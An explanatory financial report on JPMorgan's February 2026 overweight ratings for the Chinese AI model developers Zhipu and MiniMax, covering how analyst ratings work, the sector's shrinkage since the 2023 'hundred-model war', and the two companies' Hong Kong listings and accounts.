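# JPMorgan's February 2026 call on Chinese AI: a consolidating sector and overweight ratings for Zhipu and MiniMax

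## What JPMorgan said in February 2026, and what an analyst's rating is

On 9 February 2026 the American bank JPMorgan sent investors a report on Chinese developers of large AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Analysts led by Olivia Xu argued that the number of capable and well-funded developers in China had fallen from more than 200 to fewer than ten. They also pointed to a worldwide AI market of $1.4 trillion by 2030. They began covering two of the remaining developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, which had both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange a month before, and rated both "overweight", the bank's top rating. Their price targets, the share prices they expected by some later date, were HK$400 for Zhipu and HK$700 for MiniMax.

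The report went only to clients. The fullest public account is Wallstreetcn's *China's AI War* (2026), a translated summary from a Chinese financial news service, which names JPMorgan Securities (China), the bank's mainland arm, as the report's publisher. The market forecast comes from Deep News' *JPMorgan Initiates MiniMax with Overweight Rating*, which puts MiniMax's target about 36% above its share price that day. Investors reacted at once, sending Zhipu's shares up by as much as 24% and MiniMax's by 11% on 10 February, according to Stock News' *JPMorgan Champions AI Leaders*. Later that week, China Daily (2026) reported that JPMorgan had named the two companies its top picks.

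The $1.4 trillion forecast covers the whole world, not just China. Xu's team expected Tencent and Alibaba, rather than the model developers, to earn most of the money in China, because the two companies already own the apps and shops through which most Chinese consumers would encounter AI.

### The two companies

Professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, including Tang Jie, founded Zhipu in 2019, according to Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026). Tang, the chairman Liu Debing, three colleagues and their holding vehicles vote their shares as a block, which made up just under 30% of the company in July 2026. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu on its listing, calls it China's largest independent developer, where "independent" means that it does not belong to a big internet platform such as Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance.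 Zhipu sells its models, called GLM, mostly to Chinese organisations in regulated fields, such as government bodies, financial firms and state-owned enterprises. It also offers programmers a subscription called the GLM Coding Plan, which China Daily likens to Anthropic's Claude Code.

Zhipu uses several names. It listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, and many translated articles use that name or a shortened form of it. Qi explains in *China's Zhipu AI launches US$560 million share sale* that the company markets itself abroad as Z.ai. In June 2026 it proposed changing its official English name to Z.AI Co.

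MiniMax is a Shanghai company also known as Xiyu Technology, according to TMTPost (2026). Its founder, Yan Junjie, heads the group of controlling shareholders, and its backers include Alibaba, the game maker miHoYo and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, as Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts* reported. It makes the M-series of text models, the Hailuo video generator, and models for speech and music. It also runs Talkie (Xingye in China), an app in which people chat with AI characters. By the end of September 2025, more than 200 million people and more than 100,000 businesses and developers had used its products, according to the Hong Kong market-data site etnet.

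The two businesses had little in common beyond the technology. MiniMax earned 73% of its revenue outside China in the first nine months of 2025, and that revenue came in roughly equal parts from its companion app, video and other media tools, and developers. Zhipu earned 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 by installing models on customers' own machines.

### How a model developer makes money

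Both companies are model developers, meaning they train their own large general-purpose models instead of building products on other companies' models. Training is the computing that produces a model, and inference is the computing a finished model uses to answer each request. The distinction matters for the accounts because companies generally book training as research and development, and inference for paying customers as a direct cost of what they sell.

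Customers can use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers over the internet. Developers usually charge by the token, which is about a word or part of one. MiniMax's M3 model of June 2026, for example, cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter, according to an online summary of J.P. Morgan's *What has changed since the M3 release on June 1?* (2026). At those prices, sending 10,000 tokens of code and receiving a 2,000-token answer costs about half a US cent, so an API business needs enormous volume.

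In on-premise deployment, the developer installs the model on the customer's own machines. Banks and government offices often insist on this because their data can stay in the building. Press translations also call it "localized" or "private" deployment.

A developer can also publish a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. This is called releasing open weights, and Zhipu and MiniMax have both done it. Releasing a model this way attracts users and attention, but it also lets other companies host the same model and sell access for less than the developer charges for its API.

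Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product. Wallstreetcn reports that Zhipu's gross margin in the first half of 2025 was 59.1% for on-premise work and minus 0.4% for cloud services. Zhipu therefore kept about 59 yuan of every 100 yuan of on-premise sales to cover research, salaries and other expenses, but lost 0.4 yuan on every 100 yuan of cloud sales before paying for any of these. A company with a healthy gross margin can still be unprofitable, since gross margin excludes training costs, which can use up all of the gross profit.

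### Ratings and price targets

Bank analysts write this kind of research for the bank's clients, mainly fund managers, who pay for it through trading commissions or separate fees. The companies covered do not pay for the reports, though they may well pay the bank for other services. JPMorgan's analysts follow more than 5,000 companies, according to the bank's *Global Research*. An analyst "initiates" coverage of a company by publishing a first report with a rating, and normally a price target and financial forecasts, then revises them as results come in.

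JPMorgan defines its ratings at the back of every report. Overweight means the analyst expects the stock's total return (price change plus dividends) to beat the average for the stocks that the analyst or their team covers. Neutral means an expected return in line with that average, and underweight means one below it. The forecast now covers the period of the price target, whereas in 2022 it covered "six to twelve months".

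Overweight is therefore a relative judgement, as an odd case from the bank's American research shows. J.P. Morgan's *Another Blow to the Story* (2024) covers Progyny, a fertility-benefits company that had just lost a client worth about 13% of its revenue. The analyst cut the price target from $31 to $22, about 10% below the share price of $24.44, but kept the rating at overweight. That is coherent only if the analyst expected the rest of the coverage list to do even worse, or had not yet brought the rating into line with the target. JPMorgan had rated Progyny overweight at every update since October 2021, when the price was $61.27, so a JPMorgan client who bought then and held had lost 60%.

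JPMorgan's rating definitions make an exception for "our Asia (ex-Australia and ex-India) and U.K. small- and mid-cap" research, in which analysts compare a share with a national market index instead of the shares on their own coverage list. It is unclear whether "small- and mid-cap" applies to Asia as well as the U.K. If it applies only to the U.K., the February ratings compared Zhipu and MiniMax with an index, not with the other technology companies that Xu's team covers.

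Journalists often shorten an overweight rating to "buy". Oninvest's *China's two AI tigers have doubled since their IPOs*, for example, treated the two overweight ratings as buy recommendations. This has some basis, since JPMorgan files overweight under "buy" in the table of ratings that American rules require. But the top rating is common. In April 2026 the bank rated 51% of the companies it covers overweight and only 12% underweight, according to the table in *Flows & Positioning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a JPMorgan strategy report that circulates in an unofficial copy.

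A price target is an estimate of what a share will be worth on a given date. The analyst forecasts the company's finances and uses a valuation method to turn the forecast into a price per share. For Progyny, the method was to multiply forecast operating earnings by seven. The target changes if the forecast does, and the bank owes investors nothing if the shares trade at a different price. The February press accounts give the targets of HK$400 and HK$700 without dates, which leaves out the period the ratings cover as well. JPMorgan's June 2026 target for MiniMax was for December of that year, and the February targets may have had the same horizon.

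### Conflicts of interest

JPMorgan warns on the front page of its reports that it "does and seeks to do business" with the companies its analysts cover. For example, *CVS Shift to VBC with SGFY Acquisition* (Gill and Sternick, 2022) rated the American pharmacy chain CVS Health overweight. The report also disclosed that within the previous year JPMorgan had helped manage a public offering of CVS securities and had received investment-banking fees from the company, and that it expected to earn or seek more such fees within the next three months. These ties don't make the rating wrong, but a client would want to know about them.

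Several rules and promises are meant to separate the analysts from the bankers. Regulators require banks to disclose such relationships. Analysts certify that the views are their own and that no part of their pay depends on a particular recommendation, although their pay does depend partly on the whole firm's revenues. J.P. Morgan's *Disclosures* says that staff outside research may not influence the content, but also that the bank's trading desks may trade on the analysts' views, so the research "may not be independent" of the bank's own trading interests. Zhang and colleagues disclose in their own report that the American rule restricting analysts' personal trading and their contacts with covered companies may not bind the bank's analysts outside the United States, and the February report came from the bank's mainland Chinese arm.

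Both companies' shares trade in Hong Kong, where the market regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission, requires banks that sponsored or underwrote a listing not to publish research on the company for a period after the shares are priced. This prevents a bank from selling shares to the public and then immediately recommending them. JPMorgan published about a month after the two listings. The rule would have applied to JPMorgan only if it had sponsored or underwritten one of them.

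JPMorgan did not lead either listing. The Chinese investment bank CICC was the only sponsor of Zhipu's listing, according to the brokerage uSMART, and CICC and the Swiss bank UBS sponsored MiniMax's. CICC was again the sole agent when Zhipu sold new shares in July 2026, and Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) mentions no share sale in the preceding twelve months other than the listing. A Hong Kong listing usually has a longer list of underwriters below the sponsors, and it is unclear whether JPMorgan was on either company's list. It is also unclear whether JPMorgan worked on MiniMax's later fundraising or on the convertible bonds that Zhipu issued after its July share sale.

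Xu's team forecast that both companies would need outside money in 2026 and again in 2027, about 5 billion yuan a year for Zhipu and $700 million a year for MiniMax. Raising that much would generate fees for the banks that arrange it. Of all the companies JPMorgan rated overweight in April 2026, 83% had been investment-banking clients within the past year, compared with 74% of those rated underweight. The gap could mean that analysts go easy on clients, or equally that companies with good prospects raise more money. We can't tell which from these figures.

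### A report known at second hand

The February report would have included disclosures on Zhipu and MiniMax like those on CVS, and they would probably settle the matter, but the press summaries leave them out. JPMorgan forbids clients to share its research without written consent, so outsiders have to rely on articles by journalists who saw the report, translations of those articles, and brokers' websites that republished the translations.

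Press reports of analysts' notes contain errors, some of them large. Wallstreetcn counts ten remaining developers in its introduction but quotes JPMorgan as saying fewer than ten. Stock News dates the forecast of 127% annual revenue growth for Zhipu from 2025 to 2030, while Deep News and Wallstreetcn date it from 2026 to 2030. At that rate, revenue would multiply about 27 times over four years and about 60 times over five. In June 2026, GMT8 Press' *HSBC* (2026) credited a note on MiniMax to HSBC in the headline and to J.P. Morgan in the text. The headline was probably right, because the note's rating was "hold", which is not on JPMorgan's scale.

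## From more than 200 Chinese model developers to fewer than ten, 2023 to January 2026

JPMorgan's figure of more than 200 developers refers to 2023, when Chinese companies, universities and even some cities rushed to build alternatives to ChatGPT. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but not in China, so the domestic market was open to anyone who could build a substitute. By March 2023, Chinese entrepreneurs were calling the rush the "hundred-model war". In *Hundred Model War*, Colville found one of the phrase's earliest printed uses in an interview from that month, in which an unnamed founder predicted that the competition would end with a few strong models.

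On 16 March 2023 Baidu, China's main search company, presented Ernie Bot with prerecorded demonstrations, and its shares fell about 10% during the event, according to TMTPost's *中国大模型简史03*, a Chinese history of the period. Between 9 and 11 April, the security company 360, the image-recognition firm SenseTime, the internet company Kunlun and Alibaba all showed models. On 11 April High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, announced a model project that became DeepSeek. In July, more than 30 teams exhibited at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. TMTPost's *A Brief Competitive Landscape Analysis of Chinese AI Big Models* (2023) lists education companies and financial institutions among the entrants.

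### Why entry was easy

Well-known founders could raise money quickly. Wang Xiaochuan, who had started the search engine Sogou, registered Baichuan on 24 March 2023 with $50 million from himself and friends. The company published its first model less than three months later, and by September it was close to a funding round at a $1 billion valuation, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. American dollar funds were investing less in early-stage Chinese companies by then, but domestic investors were willing to invest. In the three months to May 2024, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and 01.AI all reached valuations between $1.2 billion and $2.5 billion with mostly Chinese backing, as The Irish Times' *Chinese AI start-ups power ahead in the race to overtake ChatGPT* (2024) reported. Alibaba alone invested in at least five of the leading start-ups, according to *Large language model development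 in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, a commentary from MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

Newcomers also had open models to start from. On 14 March 2023, Zhipu and Tsinghua University published the weights of ChatGLM-6B, a model small enough to run on a single good graphics card. The licence first allowed only research use, but in July Zhipu opened the model to businesses that registered. Alibaba's and Baidu's cloud services offered Meta's open model Llama 2, according to The China Project's *This is the state of generative AI in China*. A company could adapt one of these models, or train a small model with the same design, and announce the result as its own. Most open Chinese models had 6 to 13 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the model behind the first ChatGPT, so they were far cheaper to train.

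Local governments helped, with Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen all issuing support policies in mid-2023. Beijing's included 21 measures on computing power, data, models and regulation (Jin, 2023, *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector*). Cities later added "computing vouchers" that start-ups could spend on time in data centres. By March 2024 at least 17 cities had promised them, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000 each (China Economic Review, *China offers AI 'vouchers' to start-ups*). Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, offered up to 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million (FPRI, 2025, *From Vouchers to Visas*). Even that was about a fiftieth of Baichuan's initial funding, and most of the vouchers came after the first wave of launches, so they probably helped small teams keep going more than they helped create them.

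Developers could sell to state customers without having a popular app. On-premise work, much of it for these customers, was still the industry's largest source of revenue in October 2026, according to Huxiu's *大模型的钱都被谁赚走了？* (2026), a Chinese article on who makes money from large models. Some companies also had a political motive. An entrepreneur quoted by Colville said in 2024 that a company without a model risked looking inactive.

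Colville describes loose oversight that let many companies in, while MERICS blames heavy regulation for China's late start. The rules applied mainly to launching a service to the public, which may explain why these accounts differ. Developers could train and announce models throughout spring 2023, but the first eight approved models didn't reach the public until August.

### What "more than 200" could mean

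JPMorgan's count covers only "capable and well-funded" developers, according to both Wallstreetcn and a second translation on the brokerage site Longport. Taken literally, that means China once had over 200 developers with both the skill and the money to compete, but the published counts measure other things.

The early figures are counts of models, not developers. Lin (2023) takes its figure from a report on released models with more than a billion parameters, which included research projects that predated ChatGPT. Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023) reported a count by the consultancy CCID that went back to 2019 and included models from universities and research institutes. The count nearest to JPMorgan's number comes from Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, who complained in a November 2023 speech that Chinese developers had released 238 models by October. South China Morning Post's *Chinese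 tech companies' frenzy over AI large language models* covered the speech, and ThePrint adds that Li took the figure from a third-party report. Many developers release several models, so 238 models meant fewer than 238 developers. Li also had a commercial reason to call the other models a waste, since Baidu wanted other companies to build their applications on Ernie.

The Irish Times counted companies instead and found more than 260 in May 2024. It included any company trying to repeat the success of OpenAI and Anthropic.

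The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, keeps a register of generative AI services that began with the approvals of August 2023. Companies must file a service if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) and China Daily (2025) give earlier totals. The register counts services, so one company can appear several times, and a filing does not prove that the company trained the underlying model from scratch. *China's Hundred Model War and the Race That Reshaped Global AI*, published on the personal website Meta-Guide, gives the widest count, which includes every publicly disclosed Chinese model.

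| Date | Number | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2023 | 79 | Released models with over a billion parameters | Lin |
| July 2023 | 130 | Models launched since 2019, including universities' | Caixin |
| October 2023 | 238 | Released models | South China Morning Post |
| December 2023 | 64 | Registered services | Cui |
| May 2024 | More than 260 | Companies trying to compete | The Irish Times |
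| Mid-2024 | More than 300 | Models | Colville |
| December 2024 | 302 | Registered services | Cui |
| July 2025 | About 1,509 | Publicly disclosed models | Meta-Guide |
| August 2025 | 538 | Registered services | China Daily |
| December 2025 | 748 | Registered services | MLex |

According to CGTN's *China's generative AI service users surpass 600 million* (2025), 238 services joined the register during 2024. Li's figure of 238 refers to models, not to these services.

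Registrations kept rising while serious developers gave up. Companies registered 446 services in 2025, more than in all previous years combined, while 01.AI stopped training its own models that year. Most of the new services likely run on other companies' open models, which would explain both trends, but the totals alone can't confirm this. Beijing alone had more than 200 registered models in January 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). JPMorgan's starting count for developers in the whole country was also more than 200, and a month later the bank put that count below ten, so registrations are a poor measure of how many developers remain.

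Most of the 200 developers were never serious contenders, so a stricter starting figure would be much lower. Of the 300-odd models in mid-2024, Chinese government statisticians considered only about 100 substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT, according to Colville. In late 2023 Osawa and Yang, writing for the technology news site The Information, described the field as the biggest internet companies plus "dozens of startups". If only "capable and well-funded" developers are counted at both dates, the number probably fell from several dozen to about ten, which is still a steep drop.

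### Training costs and chips

By September 2023, analysts and investors were predicting a shakeout. Esme Pau, an analyst at the Australian bank Macquarie, told Reuters that chip restrictions, high costs and competition would eliminate weaker models within six to twelve months. Yuan Hongwei, a venture capitalist who had backed Baichuan, expected only two or three general-purpose models to dominate. Pau was right about the causes but early, since the best-known retreats came about 16 months later.

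Training costs rose as developers moved from small models to ones that could compete with the American leaders. In October 2024, Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who founded 01.AI, told TMTPost (2024) that the cost would leave fewer companies doing pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He still thought that neither money nor chips would stop China's six leading start-ups if they had the talent and the will. But by January 2025, he was saying in KrASIA's interview *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot* that only tech giants could afford to train the largest models.

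American export rules restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, which made computing power harder to get as well as expensive. The large platforms kept much of the available supply. Two employees said in early 2024 that Alibaba Cloud gave most of its advanced chips to other Alibaba businesses, according to Silicon UK's *China Offers Start-Ups AI Computing Vouchers*. Leading Chinese start-ups typically worked with thousands of chips while OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI were building clusters of 100,000, according to *Cover Story*, a Caixin article on the start-ups reprinted by Global Neighbours.

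DeepSeek was better placed than most because High-Flyer had already collected 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Even so, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that the chip bans were his main problem and that money had never been a problem. He estimated that China's best developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He said less efficient model design and training doubled the requirement, and less efficient use of data doubled it again.

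Chip limits may have done less to reduce the number of developers than Liang's complaint suggests. Kyle Miller of Georgetown University, quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share*, does not think they stop Chinese companies from building models close to the American frontier. He thinks the shortage hurts companies when they have to serve large numbers of users. In January 2026, for example, Zhipu cut sales of its coding product to 20% of the previous level because demand had overwhelmed its servers. But Miller was describing companies that were still competing. 01.AI owned no advanced chips and rented computing from cloud providers, so it had to pay them again for each new model.

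### The price war of May 2024

On 6 May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, an open model, and priced its API at 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Baidu was then charging 120 yuan per million output tokens for Ernie 4.0, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. V2 was cheap to run partly because DeepSeek had redesigned how the model keeps track of earlier text, which cut memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount. Rivals responded within days of V2's release.

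| Date in May 2024 | Developer and model | Old price per million tokens | New price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Zhipu, GLM-3-Turbo | 5 yuan | 1 yuan |
| 15 | ByteDance, Doubao Pro | New price list | 0.8 yuan |
| 21 | Alibaba, Qwen-Long | 20 yuan | 0.5 yuan |
| 21 | Baidu, Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | Paid | Free |
| 22 | Tencent, Hunyuan-Lite | Paid | Free |
| 22 | iFlytek, Spark Lite | Paid | Free |

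ByteDance claimed its price was 99% below the industry average for business users (Fortune, 2024). Liang considered ByteDance the first real follower, because Zhipu had cut the price of only an entry-level product and kept its better models expensive. He said DeepSeek's price left a small profit and that winning customers from rivals had not been its main purpose. KrASIA put the gross margin above 70% when High-Flyer's servers were fully used, which is consistent with Liang's "small profit" only if the servers were often idle or he was counting other costs.

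The free models were usually the weaker ones. iFlytek still charged 21 yuan per million tokens for Spark3.5 Max, its best model, and Tencent cut the price of Hunyuan-Pro by 70% instead of making it free.

Start-ups had more to lose than the platforms. Fu Sheng, who runs the app developer Cheetah Mobile, pointed out that the big companies were using cheap models to attract cloud customers, while start-ups had no such business (Zheng, 2024, *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*). Lee refused to join in, saying that price wars hurt everyone, and kept 01.AI's Yi-Large at 20 yuan, 40 times the new price of Qwen-Long. Zhang Junlin, a research head at the social network Sina Weibo, predicted that the price cuts would eliminate some developers, and more in the second half of the year.

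When 01.AI did retreat, Lee blamed the cost of training, not the price of its API. But price cuts reduced the income that could have paid for training. Price cuts can also increase use, as Zhang noted, so a developer with low enough costs could come out ahead. The other developers lost the most obvious way to pay for their next model.

### 01.AI, Baichuan and DeepSeek's R1

01.AI began breaking up its training operation in mid-December 2024. By the end of the month Alibaba had offered jobs to members of the pre-training team, and its cloud division had taken in the infrastructure team. On 2 January 2025 the two companies announced a joint laboratory for large industrial models. Yicai's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team* cited sources who said the companies had agreed a price for a team of about 60 people. Lee denied any sale and said 01.AI would keep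 training models, but none larger than Yi-Lightning, its 2024 model.

On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, an open model that works through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's best model of that kind. Until then, a business that wanted a strong Chinese model usually had to pay its developer, but now it could download one. Even the platforms used DeepSeek's models. Baidu launched a search feature on 16 February that combined R1 with its own Ernie, and Alibaba's and ByteDance's workplace apps both added DeepSeek, according to Global Neighbours' *Cover Story* on DeepSeek's rise.

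01.AI's first retreat came before R1, but R1 completed it. The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"* reported that by March the company had stopped training its own large models and was adapting DeepSeek's for clients in finance, gaming and law. Lee now argued that pre-training made sense only for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Among Chinese developers, he expected only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to survive, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025). He was not a neutral forecaster, since by then his own business depended on DeepSeek's models and Alibaba was one of his main investors.

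Baichuan narrowed its business instead. On 3 March 2025 it dissolved the team that sold to financial firms, and the staff signed departure agreements the same day, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI startup Baichuan shifts focus to core business* (2025). The Korea Times (2025) reported that the company wanted to focus its resources on its "core medical businesses". In an open letter that April, Wang said Baichuan would direct its models towards diagnosis, treatment and medical research, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025). Baichuan therefore stopped competing in general-purpose models but continued to develop models, so whether it counts as an exit depends on whether JPMorgan was counting general-purpose developers or all model developers.

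According to Osawa's *DeepSeek's Success Contrasts With China AI Startups' Struggles*, the press had grouped both companies with Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun as the "six little dragons", the best-known start-ups building general-purpose models. The other four adapted and kept developing models. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said he would have published open models from the first day if he could start again. Moonshot cut its marketing to put more effort into training, according to News Minimalist's *Chinese AI start-ups are reshaping business strategies*. Liang had guessed in July 2024 that two or three of the six might survive, and Lee had expected none to, but four did.

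### Were there fewer than ten in February 2026?

The press summaries don't list JPMorgan's survivors, but six companies clearly belong among them. Alibaba and ByteDance had the money, and each had privately shown interest in ordering more than 200,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by IEEE ComSoc. High-Flyer backed DeepSeek, Alibaba backed Moonshot, and Zhipu and MiniMax had just raised money by going public. In late January, IEEE ComSoc named Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax among a handful of front-runners.

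"Well-funded" describes Zhipu and MiniMax only if it means able to raise money. Neither had enough cash to reach profitability, and JPMorgan expected both to need more outside money.

Tencent, Baidu and StepFun bring the total to nine, just within "fewer than ten". Tencent and Baidu were well funded, but both had started using DeepSeek's model in their products in early 2025, which raised questions about their own models. Later evidence supports including at least Tencent, whose model was among the five most used on OpenRouter by July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). StepFun was the least prominent of the four dragons still developing general-purpose models.

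The count of fewer than ten developers no longer holds if Xiaomi and Meituan are included. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household appliances, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of all tokens on OpenRouter, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Meituan, the food-delivery company, entered AI in June 2023, when it agreed to buy Light Years Beyond, a start-up whose founder had fallen ill. Gul dates Meituan's entry to June 2026, but the model it released then, LongCat 2.0, was a second version. Large companies from other industries were training models from scratch after the hundred-model war had supposedly ended. Osawa's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* gives Xiaomi, Meituan and the game maker miHoYo as examples.

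Popularity on OpenRouter depends on price as well as quality, so it does not establish whether Xiaomi was "capable" in February. But a rule that excludes Xiaomi because it mainly sells phones would also exclude Alibaba, which mainly runs online shops. Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime also have their own models, and Huawei has ample money. Its Pangu models are meant for work such as mining, railways and weather forecasting, which may be why an analyst of internet companies would leave it out. Adding these three companies, Xiaomi and Meituan brings the count to 14.

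JPMorgan later used a different test. In June 2026 Alex Yao, its head of China equity research, spoke of a small group of leading companies with "global competitiveness", according to Digital Today. This test is easier to defend because a rich company with a decent model can fail it. Gul, writing in November, sees dozens of Chinese companies producing competitive models, but he counts companies that lead in a single category, such as ByteDance in video, and still includes Baichuan.

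## The January 2026 listings and the two companies' accounts

Zhipu and MiniMax had been public for only a month when JPMorgan rated them. Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* (2026), and MiniMax's followed the next day. Both companies listed under Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules, which is for technology companies that cannot meet the ordinary financial tests.

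### The offerings

Zhipu sold 37.4 million shares at HK$116.20 each, which valued the company at about HK$51 billion, according to Baker McKenzie's *Knowledge Atlas Technology global offering and HK listing* (2026). It raised HK$4.35 billion, or HK$4.17 billion after expenses. MiniMax sold 29.2 million shares at HK$165, the top of its price range, and raised HK$4.82 billion, as DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO* reported. The company had planned to sell 25.4 million shares.

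Small investors applied for 1,159 times as many Zhipu shares as the company had first set aside for them. An applicant for the minimum of 100 shares had a one-in-twenty chance of getting them, according to Zhipu's allotment announcement. For MiniMax, small investors applied for 1,837 times as many shares as were first set aside for them, according to TechNode's *miHoYo-backed AI firm MiniMax jumps on Hong Kong debut* (2026).

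Most of the shares in both offerings went to cornerstone investors, who commit to buying a fixed amount before the offering opens in return for a guaranteed allotment. Eleven of them took 69% of Zhipu's offering, including the insurer Taikang Life and the fund managers GF Fund and WT Asset Management. The largest, a fund that took 32% of the offering, was closely linked to an existing shareholder, so a good part of the demand came from people who already had an interest in the company. MiniMax's 14 cornerstone investors included Alibaba, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund and South Korea's Mirae Asset. They put in about $350 million, more than half the money raised, according to The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax's IPO* (2026).

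Some of the big platforms owned stakes in their smaller rivals. Before MiniMax's listing, Alibaba held 13.7% of the company and Tencent held 2.6%, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*. After Zhipu's listing, Tencent held 1.6% of that company and Meituan held 3.9%.

The Star's *MiniMax shares double in IPO debut* (2026) reports that MiniMax's shares closed 109% above the offer price on their first day, while Zhipu had a "more modest debut". Zhipu's shares slipped to HK$116.10 on its first day, just below the offer price, and CICC, the bank running the offering, bought 722,600 of them to support the price. Knowledge Atlas Technology disclosed that CICC later sold those shares for between HK$190.70 and HK$262. The last sale, on 2 February, was at HK$246.40, so Zhipu's share price had already more than doubled a week before JPMorgan recommended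 the shares.

The strong demand also let CICC use an option to have Zhipu issue another 5.6 million shares at the offer price, raising another HK$633 million. Those shares began trading on 9 February, the day of JPMorgan's report.

### Who could sell, and when

Zhipu's cornerstone investors could not sell their shares until 7 July 2026. Shareholders from before the listing, who together held 91.5% of the company, had to wait until 7 January 2027, because Chinese law bars them from selling for a year after a company lists.

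That left about 17.4 million shares, or 3.9% of the company, for everybody else to trade. At the 2 February price, those shares were worth about HK$4.3 billion and the whole company about HK$110 billion. Zhipu warned that so few investors held its shares that even small trades could move the price a lot. The 24% jump on the day after JPMorgan's report therefore took far less buying than it would have at a company whose shares traded freely.

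MiniMax is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so the Chinese one-year rule does not cover it. The Hong Kong exchange's own rules restricted share sales by Yan and one other holder of shares with ten votes each, as well as by the large outside investors whose early backing helped the company qualify for listing. These lock-ups were longer because MiniMax listed as a "pre-commercial" company, one whose revenue was still below the exchange's threshold. They would shorten if the exchange removed that label, and MiniMax expected its 2025 revenue to be high enough for that.

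### The accounts that investors had in February

The latest accounts ran to June 2025 for Zhipu (Knowledge Atlas Technology) and to September 2025 for MiniMax. They come from the draft prospectuses the companies published before listing.

| | Zhipu, January to June 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 190.9 million yuan | $53.4 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | 325% | 175% |
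| Gross margin | 50.0% | 23.3% |
| Research and development | 1,594.7 million yuan | $180.3 million |
| Computing to serve customers | 35.8 million yuan | About $37 million or more |
| Computing for training | Part of research spending | About $142 million, part of research spending |
| Net loss | 2,357.9 million yuan | $512.0 million |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,752.0 million yuan | $186.3 million |
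| Cash at the end of the period | 2,552.0 million yuan | $362.6 million |
| Cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit | 8,943.1 million yuan (October 2025) | $1,046.2 million (September 2025) |

At about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, Zhipu earned around $4.4 million a month and MiniMax $5.9 million. Zhipu nevertheless spent about $37 million a month on research, nearly twice as much as MiniMax, partly because it had 657 people in research and development and MiniMax had around 300. According to Wallstreetcn, JPMorgan put training at 93% of Zhipu's computing costs in 2025 and 80% of MiniMax's. MiniMax's share is almost the same by the company's own figures.

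Zhipu's 325% growth in first-half revenue overstates its growth for the year. The company books all the revenue from an on-premise installation when the customer accepts the finished work, and in 2024 only 14% of its annual revenue came in the first half. A few installations finished earlier in the year could therefore multiply first-half revenue without changing the annual total much. *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom* (Mo and Chen, 2026), published after JPMorgan's note, reported growth of 132% for the whole of 2025.

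### Why the reported losses are so large

Before listing, both companies had raised money by selling shares that investors could, in some circumstances, return for cash. Accounting rules treat such shares as debt. MiniMax recorded its preferred shares at their estimated market value, so whenever the company became more valuable, the debt grew and MiniMax had to book the increase as a loss, even though no money left the company. These non-cash losses made up $313.5 million of its $512.0 million loss, and MiniMax warned that its full-year loss would rise partly because its valuation was rising.

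Zhipu recorded its version at the present value of what it might have to repay, so its charge of 429.3 million yuan was more like interest building up on a loan. The charge made up a smaller part of its loss.

Investors gave up these rights when the companies listed, and the debt turned into ordinary equity. As a result, the companies' balance sheets no longer looked alarming. In September 2025 MiniMax's liabilities exceeded its assets by $1.3 billion, but $2.3 billion of those liabilities were preferred shares. Without them, its assets would have exceeded its liabilities by about $1 billion.

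The adjusted losses in the table leave out these charges, along with listing costs and shares given to staff. Leaving out the staff shares is more questionable because they reduce every other shareholder's stake, even though they use no cash. Zhipu's expense for them rose from 4.2 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 158.9 million in the first half of 2025.

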